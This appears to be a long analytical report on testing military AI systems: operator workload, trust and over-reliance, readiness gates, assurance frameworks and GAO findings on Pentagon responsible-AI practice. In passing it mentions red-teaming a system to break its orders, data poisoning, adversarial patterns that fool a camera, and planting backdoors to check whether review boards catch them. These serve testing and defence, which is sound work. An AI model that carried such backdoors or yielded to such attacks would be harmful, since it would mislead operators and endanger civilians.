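A crew may get good results in a two-hour trial by working at a pace it could not keep up all night. Testers therefore measure workload, most often with NASA's Task Load Index, which asks people to rate mental, physical and time demands, along with their effort, frustration and performance. They can also add a small second task, such as answering radio calls, and time the replies. If replies take four seconds without the software and nine with it, the software is probably taking up attention the crew needs for other work.

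Situation awareness means knowing what is going on around you. Testers measure it by pausing a simulation at random moments, blanking the screens and asking questions such as "Which aircraft is closest to the base?" Suppose operators answer 80% of these questions correctly when they work by hand and 50% when the software does most of the work. Their decisions may be just as accurate while the software works, but they will struggle to take over if it fails.

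The DASH trials included some of these measurements. An Air Force laboratory collected data on performance, workload and teamwork in the second trial, though the department's account gives no workload scores. Elizabeth Frost, the laboratory's trial leader, says in Executive Gov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* that a well-designed team of people and machines can free an operator's mental resources. That is plausible, but the operator also has to use the freed attention to check the AI's advice.

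Trust is harder to measure. *Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024) advises military testers to distinguish trust, which people develop, from trustworthiness, which is a property of the system. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that advises the Pentagon, created a questionnaire called the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST). Researchers previously had to infer trust from how much people relied on a system, according to *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems* (Porter and Fealing, 2022). TOAST gives separate scores for how well users think they understand the system and how well they think it performs.

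Separate scores help explain why users behave as they do. If a crew rejects good advice and rates the system as hard to understand, training may help. If the crew understands the system but thinks it performs badly, testers should look for the failures that created that impression. Testers should be careful with other questionnaires, since *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* notes that even the commonly used Trust in Automation Scale had not previously been comprehensively validated.

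But a questionnaire cannot replace counting how often people accept AI advice. The West Point cadets expressed slightly more trust in AI than the public (0.61 against 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1), yet they followed wrong AI advice less than half as often. In the combined sample, views of AI did not significantly predict mistakes. Results also depend on which question is asked, since cadets were more likely than the public to call AI exciting but less likely to think it more accurate than people.

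Horowitz and Kahn found that people with more positive views of AI were more likely to take its advice. This shows only that trust can predict acceptance. Accepting more advice is an improvement if the system is right 97% of the time, but dangerous if it is right only half the time.

The same problem affects reports that trust grew during a trial. Lt. Ashley Nguyen, who took part in the third DASH trial, told Henley that some of the software's plans were "about 80% solutions" and that this had increased her trust. No trust score can distinguish between operators who trust the software but still fix the other 20% of each plan, which is reasonable, and operators who have stopped looking for it, which could lead to a disaster.

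### Explanations, displayed confidence and training

Developers often try to improve people's judgement by having the software explain its advice or display its confidence. The evidence that this works is mixed. In the 2024 review, neither explanations nor displayed confidence made a significant difference. In their 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that human-AI teams had a larger advantage over people working alone when the AI explained its advice.

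Both results could be right, since the 2026 finding comes from newer kinds of AI. It also concerns how much better people do with AI than alone, and they can improve without recognising bad advice. If the AI is better than its users, a fluent explanation will improve their results simply by making them accept more of the AI's recommendations, but they could also accept more of its mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite research which found that overly simple or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, and that features which prompt users to check the answer independently work best.

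Showing users an AI's confidence can help only if that confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Confidence as inflated as the Air Force recogniser's would probably mislead them.

Before fielding, testers can give explanations to a random half of the users and compare the two halves on *d′* and accuracy. If explanations reduce over-reliance from 70% to 50%, testers will need about 90 wrong answers in each half for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They should make some explanations for wrong advice as persuasive as those for right advice, because a language model can write a convincing argument for either.

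Training is promising but largely untested. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's teaching about AI and military decisions may explain why cadets made fewer mistakes. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they believed the adviser had been extensively tested, while the comparison group hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers. Paying attention to testing is a sensible habit in service, but it could not help in the experiment because the description of the adviser was unrelated to whether its advice was right.

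However, the researchers did not randomly assign people to training. The cadets were already better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right compared with 52% for the public. They also took the survey three years later than the public and earned a small course bonus for completing it, and people who choose a military academy may be unusually careful in a military exercise. Adjusting for practice scores accounts for only some of these differences.

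The Army could get better evidence by training a random half of its crews before the trial and the rest after it. The training should include examples of the system's real mistakes. A general introduction to AI might increase over-reliance, if Horowitz and Kahn are right that people with a little knowledge of AI follow its advice most readily.

### From volunteers to crews

Cadets are young and have not yet commanded anyone in combat. Experienced crews may recognise bad advice more easily, or they may have relied on similar software for so long that they no longer look for mistakes. Results from civilians are even less certain to apply to military crews. The 2026 analysis found that people recruited through online piecework sites benefited less from AI than other participants did. A force should therefore test the crews that will use the system, including the least experienced ones.

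Nobody in the aircraft experiments feared for their life or had been awake all night. People changed their answers about 3 percentage points more often in the rounds made harder by time pressure and hidden features, which gives some idea of what stress might do. Testers can go further by running part of the trial at the end of a night shift, with radio traffic and other jobs to do. They cannot ethically make a crew fear that a missile is about to hit them, so the results will probably be somewhat optimistic.

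How often the advice is wrong may matter most. The researchers made the advice wrong in about half of the aircraft rounds, whereas a Patriot crew might see one false missile in thousands of flights. A research review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more automation-bias errors with software that is consistently accurate than with software whose accuracy varies. Trials with frequent mistakes will therefore tend to underestimate over-reliance.

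Testers might try to correct for this by calculation. If the AI is right with probability *p*, and *u* and *o* are the under-reliance and over-reliance rates, the team's accuracy when there are two options is

*p*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *o*)

With the rates from the earlier illustration and an AI that is right 98% of the time, the team would be right about 92% of the time. It would do worse than the AI alone, mainly because users would still reject 6% of the right advice. This calculation is only a rough guide, because real users would probably come to reject less of the right advice and catch fewer of the rare mistakes.

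The alternative is to plant mistakes at the rate expected in service, which takes far more time. At an error rate of 20%, 200 cases contain 40 mistakes, but at 2% testers need 2,000 cases to get the same number. At 30 cases an hour, that takes about 67 hours. A compromise is to test most users at 20% and a smaller group at 2%. If the smaller group accepts 90% of the mistakes (18 of 20) and the others accept 70%, assessors should use the 90% figure when they decide whether the system is safe to field.

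## Readiness scales for AI and the practice of ten Pentagon projects

A planted-error trial can show that a crew accepts 70% of a system's mistakes, but someone with the power to keep the system out of service must still decide whether that rate is tolerable. Several proposals would make this decision part of a readiness assessment designed for AI. Together they cover all four failures, but they mostly leave it to others to decide how many errors are too many. Pentagon practice is less strict than these proposals. When GAO, the congressional watchdog, surveyed ten Pentagon AI projects, officials on four said their requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment.

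### Five gates

Browne is an Air Force test pilot who manages programmes at the Pentagon, and Bailey heads a department at the National Intelligence University. Their framework keeps the idea of stages but adds five criteria, because a system can reach TRL 7 and still fail. A system has to meet a minimum standard on each criterion, so high accuracy cannot make up for an untrained crew.

| Gate | What assessors ask | Failures it covers |
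|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Does the system keep to its commanders' goals, orders and the law? | Bias |
| Justified confidence | Do tests in varied conditions, and with users, give good reason to trust it? | Drift, human-machine interaction |
| Governance | Who controls changes to the model, monitors it and can switch it off? | Drift |
| Data readiness | Do the training and test data suit the mission, and will new data arrive? | Data integrity, bias, drift |
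| Human readiness | Do users know the system's limits, and do they have procedures for using it? | Human-machine interaction |

Browne and Bailey suggest evidence for every gate. For alignment, experts would try to provoke the system into breaking its orders, for example to look for targets in a no-strike zone. For justified confidence, the evidence would include false-alarm and miss rates over a range of conditions. For governance, assessors would look for independent audits and for contract terms that let the military inspect and update the model. An independent team would then write a readiness report. Low-risk uses such as logistics would have a lighter process.

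Three of the gates cover drift. Tests measure the model's starting accuracy, the governance plan provides for monitoring, and the data gate provides new examples for retraining. But no gate requires an estimate of how fast the model's accuracy will decline, so a programme could pass all three without running a backtest.

### Trying the gates on earlier cases

The framework would probably have worked well on the Air Force's target recogniser. In a very similar example from Browne and Bailey, a drone's vision model trained only on summer images gets a low data rating for winter operations, and the developers have to collect winter images. An assessor who reasoned the same way about a recogniser trained on oblique views would have asked for overhead images.

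The data gate might not have helped at Minab, because it mainly concerns the data that developers use to train, test and retrain a model, and Maven read the school's outdated record while in use. An assessor could interpret the gate broadly enough to include the target database, but Browne and Bailey do not tell assessors to check the age of its records.

In the Patriot case, the result would have depended on which evidence the assessors chose. Browne and Bailey suggest several ways to measure human readiness, including training completion rates, surveys and simulations that test whether operators respond correctly. The crew that shot down the Tornado had completed its training, so it would have passed on that measure, but it might well have failed a simulation that included silent friendly aircraft. A programme short of time will probably choose the completion rate because it already has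 the figure.

The gates could also let through a system whose error rates differ widely between groups. Browne and Bailey warn that a model may misidentify targets that are under-represented in its training data, but they don't call for a separate error rate for each group. An assessor could therefore see only an average, which hid the difference between the groups in the checkpoint illustration.

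One of their examples is risky. They suggest that engineers might prove mathematically that a weapon "will not fire unless target is classified as hostile with >99% confidence". The proof would cover only the software's reported confidence, which was far too high in the Air Force recogniser. Such a rule is safe only if testers have checked the software's calibration in the conditions where the weapon will operate.

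### Missing pass marks

Browne and Bailey set few thresholds. They would judge a system unready if it fabricated 10% of its answers, and they say whether a 5% error rate is tolerable depends on whether the system controls a weapon or only makes recommendations. They are right not to set one limit for every system, since a route planner and an air-defence battery need different ones. But each programme then has to set its own limits before it sees any results.

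Repeated attempts can weaken even a limit set in advance. Under the framework, developers whose system fails a test fix the fault and try again. Suppose, as an illustration, that a recogniser has to be right on at least 190 of 200 pictures, or 95%, and its true accuracy is 92%. It has about a 7% chance of passing by luck. If the developers make changes that do not improve it and test it on new pictures each time, its chance of passing at least once in five attempts is

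1 − (1 − 0.069)⁵ ≈ 30%

With 1,000 pictures in each test, the chance would be below 1% even after five attempts. Assessors should therefore report every attempt and use a larger sample for a retest.

Browne and Bailey would also allow exceptions to the gates, letting a system into service with one criterion only partly met if the need was urgent and decision-makers knew about the shortfall. This is reasonable in a war, when a flawed missile warning may be better than none. But the operators need to know about the shortfall too, because a restriction such as "do not use at night" will do little good if it appears only in the readiness report.

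Browne and Bailey say they demonstrate that the framework is feasible, but their evidence is a survey of existing tools and practices. They did not try it on an actual system. One useful trial would be to have two teams assess the same systems separately and see whether they reach the same verdicts. Cohen's kappa measures how far their agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

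Suppose both teams pass 9 of 20 systems, both fail 5, and each passes 3 that the other fails. They agree on 14 of 20, or 70%. Each team passes 60% of the systems, and two teams passing systems at random at that rate would agree on 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52), or about 0.38, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. A programme's result would then depend heavily on which team assessed it. Even a high kappa would not prove the verdicts right, because both teams might overlook the same fault.

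### Other scales and official manuals

In 2022, Lavin and colleagues proposed machine-learning readiness levels, which are more similar to the TRL scale. The levels run from 0 to 9, with a review at each one. They address drift more directly than Browne and Bailey do, because the last level includes monitoring for changes in the data.

The Pentagon adopted human readiness levels in 2025. These rate the technology, whereas Browne and Bailey's last gate, which has almost the same name, concerns whether people are ready to use it. A system could need both ratings, but neither would show a tenfold gap in false alarms between two groups of civilians.

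The Pentagon's AI office has helped to develop an approach that doesn't use readiness levels. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers make a claim and gather evidence for it. The main claim is always that the system, used within a defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life. An assurance plan sets out how the developers will establish this and keep it true.

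Defining the scope is an advantage. If the Air Force had limited its recogniser's scope to oblique views of single missiles, anyone who wanted to use it on overhead views would have needed new evidence. Kapusta and colleagues also want one argument to cover risks that separate teams tend to miss. In their example, security testers check a robot's software for familiar weaknesses and a safety board checks its mechanical parts. Both may approve the robot without testing whether a misleading pattern in front of its camera could make it move dangerously.

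Kapusta and colleagues discuss biased and poor data, poisoning, drift and the difficulty of fitting AI to human operators, so their framework touches on all four failures. They require developers to assess risk but deliberately let them choose the method. A developer must therefore argue that the risk of bias is acceptable, but can do so without running a disaggregated test.

Pentagon instructions and manuals set out what the department requires, while guidebooks describe how to do it, according to CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) gives policy and procedures for operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) supports the earlier tests done during development. GAO notes that testing guidance is generally optional, so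 a measurement recommended only in a guidebook will happen only if a programme puts it into a contract or test plan.

The manual on operational testing is binding, but it still needs people to enforce it. Douglas Schmidt signed it in December 2024 as head of the test office, which lost about half its staff the following year.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), also known as JSP 936, is a ministry-wide directive on how teams should apply the ethical principles that the ministry published in 2022. These principles, which include reducing bias and ensuring reliability, overlap partly with the four failures, but they set no limit on how large a gap between groups can be.

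A companion guide for industry treats assurance as a repeated process rather than a one-off "tick-box" exercise, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. The guide also includes checklists, which can be part of a repeated process, as they are for pilots. A checklist is more than box-ticking if its items require results, such as the miss rate at night, and not only confirmation that someone has considered the matter.

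### What officials on ten projects told GAO

The Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020. A 2021 memorandum added six Responsible AI tenets, which cover governance, troops' trust, AI development and purchasing, requirements, cooperation with outsiders including allies, and the workforce. They call for testing and "real-time monitoring". In 2022 the department listed 64 efforts to put the tenets into practice. As of April 2026, 29 were still incomplete, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026).

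The tenets are not binding. Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's review, described them as something the department "has signaled that should be implemented". Their meaning has also become less clear. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that the department's January 2026 strategy said Responsible AI should use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". This requirement limits what vendors may forbid, and a model could meet it without being tested for errors.

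For this review, published on 14 October 2026, GAO selected ten AI projects from ten parts of the department, apparently one from each. They included automatic target recognition and agentic AI, meaning software that carries out tasks with some independence. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives these results:

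| Officials' answer | Projects |
|---|---|
| Requirements were not "aligned with Responsible AI tenets" | 4 of 10 |
| They "don't know" whether anyone will continuously monitor the project after deployment | 3 of 10 |
| They had "identified risk(s)" with using it "in an operational environment" | 6 of 10 |

An NPR report on the survey, carried by KJZZ, stressed the projects that had not followed the tenets, while ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* (2026) emphasised that most projects had taken at least initial steps. Both descriptions fit the answers, because a project can take an initial step and still have requirements that don't match the tenets.

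Some of the answers do not necessarily indicate a problem. Czyz said that some projects were at an early stage, when officials may not yet have decided how to monitor them, and a "don't know" does not mean that nobody will monitor the project. Still, monitoring takes preparation, because the software has to record its outputs and someone has to arrange for labels. The six projects with identified risks may be the best run of the ten. Officials on the other four may have looked carefully for risks and found none, or they may not have looked.

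Ten answers cannot show how common these problems are. If the ten were a random sample of the department's AI projects, the 95% interval would run from about 12% to 74% for the share with requirements that do not match the tenets, and from about 7% to 65% for the share whose officials did not know about monitoring. Choosing one project from each part of the department would make the sample less representative, because a part with three projects would count as much as one with a hundred.

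Self-reports are also more reliable when they admit a fault than when they deny one, because officials have little reason to tell a watchdog falsely that their project falls short but some reason to say that it complies. The four admissions are therefore fairly reliable evidence that projects can reach the stage of having written requirements without reflecting the tenets. The other answers are weaker evidence of good practice, and "aligned" is open to interpretation. GAO could learn more by asking each project for its latest error rates in different conditions, its monitoring plan and the name of the person who would act on a bad result.

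### Three people for 378 uses of AI

Officials told GAO they could apply the tenets better with access to people who understood them. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division was supposed to provide some of this help, but only three of its ten authorised posts were filled in February 2026. The working council that the division runs for the rest of the department did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Four parts of the department told GAO they had problems in that period that more cooperation could have eased.

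If reviewing each of the 378 uses took one person two weeks, three people would need 252 weeks, or nearly five years, and ten would need about a year and a half. The department leaves most of the work to the services and agencies that use the AI, so the division does not have to review everything itself. But the fewer experts the division has, the more it has to rely on what those services and agencies report about themselves.

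GAO recommended that the Pentagon deal with the staff shortage and give the council a written charter with a meeting schedule. The Pentagon agreed to both but had done neither by 22 October, eight days after publication. So short a delay means little by itself. It is more worrying that officials had told GAO they were unlikely to fill the posts while the office was being restructured.

The restructuring began in August 2025, when the AI office stopped reporting to the deputy secretary and moved under the research and engineering chief. On 13 November 2026 it became the Super Intelligence Office, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports that existing programmes will continue, and that Marine Corps guidance on the new term leaves the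 rules for responsible use unchanged. The announcement introduced a logo and a website but did not mention the Responsible AI posts.

### Testing policy and procurement

Other GAO reviews suggest why projects can reach deployment without these measurements. In December 2025, GAO compared the Pentagon's testing policies with four practices of leading companies: involving testers early, testing the product repeatedly during development, using digital models of it, and collecting users' opinions throughout. The policies for software and urgent purchases included some of these practices. The policies for major programmes and for the "middle tier", a faster route for prototypes and early fielding, largely did not, although most weapons spending goes through these two routes.

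Two of the practices matter especially for AI, although they are not specific to it. Testers who join a programme late cannot easily ask for training images from a missing angle, and a single test at the end suits a radar better than a model that developers will replace several times. GAO made 13 recommendations. The department fully agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. A month before GAO published the report, Hegseth ordered weapons-buying reforms that included streamlining test requirements and reducing test oversight. GAO did not assess whether these reforms would fix the problems it had found.

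AI contracts cause further problems. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 purchases by four federal agencies, including four by the Pentagon. Officials reported difficulty getting expert help, securing data rights, defining requirements, and arranging early testing and continuous evaluation. In some cases, companies had introduced AI to agencies that had no specific requirement for it. Such an agency has no agreed standard to test the product against. Some agencies buy AI as a continuing service rather than a product, which can make it harder to inspect the model or know when it has changed.

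The Pentagon did not systematically record what it learned from AI purchases, because its policy did not require it to. As a result, one office may discover that it needs a contractual right to see the training data, and the next may still sign a contract without one. The Pentagon agreed to change its policy. GAO chose the 13 purchases for variety and says that its results do not apply to all federal AI purchases.

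### Gates, monitoring and paperwork

Hegseth objects to reviews before fielding mainly because of delay. In a January speech he called it "unacceptable" that the department works on "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years". A review board for every AI system could become another such committee. Kapusta and colleagues reply that clear requirements would speed up fielding because developers would know what evidence to prepare. That is plausible, but they have not measured how much time their process would save.

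Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Military Times that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". He is right about most of the measurements. A commander wants to know a recogniser's miss rate in fog whether he cares about ethics or winning the battle. But responsible and effective AI can differ when errors harm people the commander is not responsible for, such as civilians at a checkpoint. A force that tests only for its own effectiveness may not look for those errors.

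Testing must continue after fielding because no review before fielding can test a system against paint that the enemy has not yet invented. Kapusta and colleagues therefore treat a system as assured only while the planned monitoring and retesting continue. But monitoring detects errors only after the system has made them. If testers need 250 labelled cases to notice that accuracy has fallen to 85%, the system will have made about 37 mistakes in those cases. That may be tolerable in a system that sorts supply requests, but two mistakes by Patriot crews killed three men. Testers therefore need to show that an air-defence system is reliable before fielding as well as after.

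The worry about paperwork applies to both. Browne and Bailey acknowledge that governance can turn into "box-checking", and suggest concrete indicators such as certification by an independent test organisation. They also propose a dashboard showing the percentage of required data collected and the hours of training completed, but a programme could raise these figures without improving anything. For example, it could collect 95% of its required pictures and have none from overhead. The Pentagon's list of 64 efforts has the same weakness. One of the first completed was the appointment of Responsible AI leads, which does not show that any system makes fewer mistakes.

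An armed force can test whether its readiness assessment catches faults by submitting systems it knows to be faulty. It could train a recogniser only on oblique views, or hide a backdoor in a model as the TrojAI testers did, then put the system through the ordinary assessment among sound ones, with its paperwork in order. If the review board passes four of ten faulty systems, its miss rate is 40%. Even if the board stops all ten, its true miss rate could be as high as 26%, so the force should repeat the test every year with new faults.
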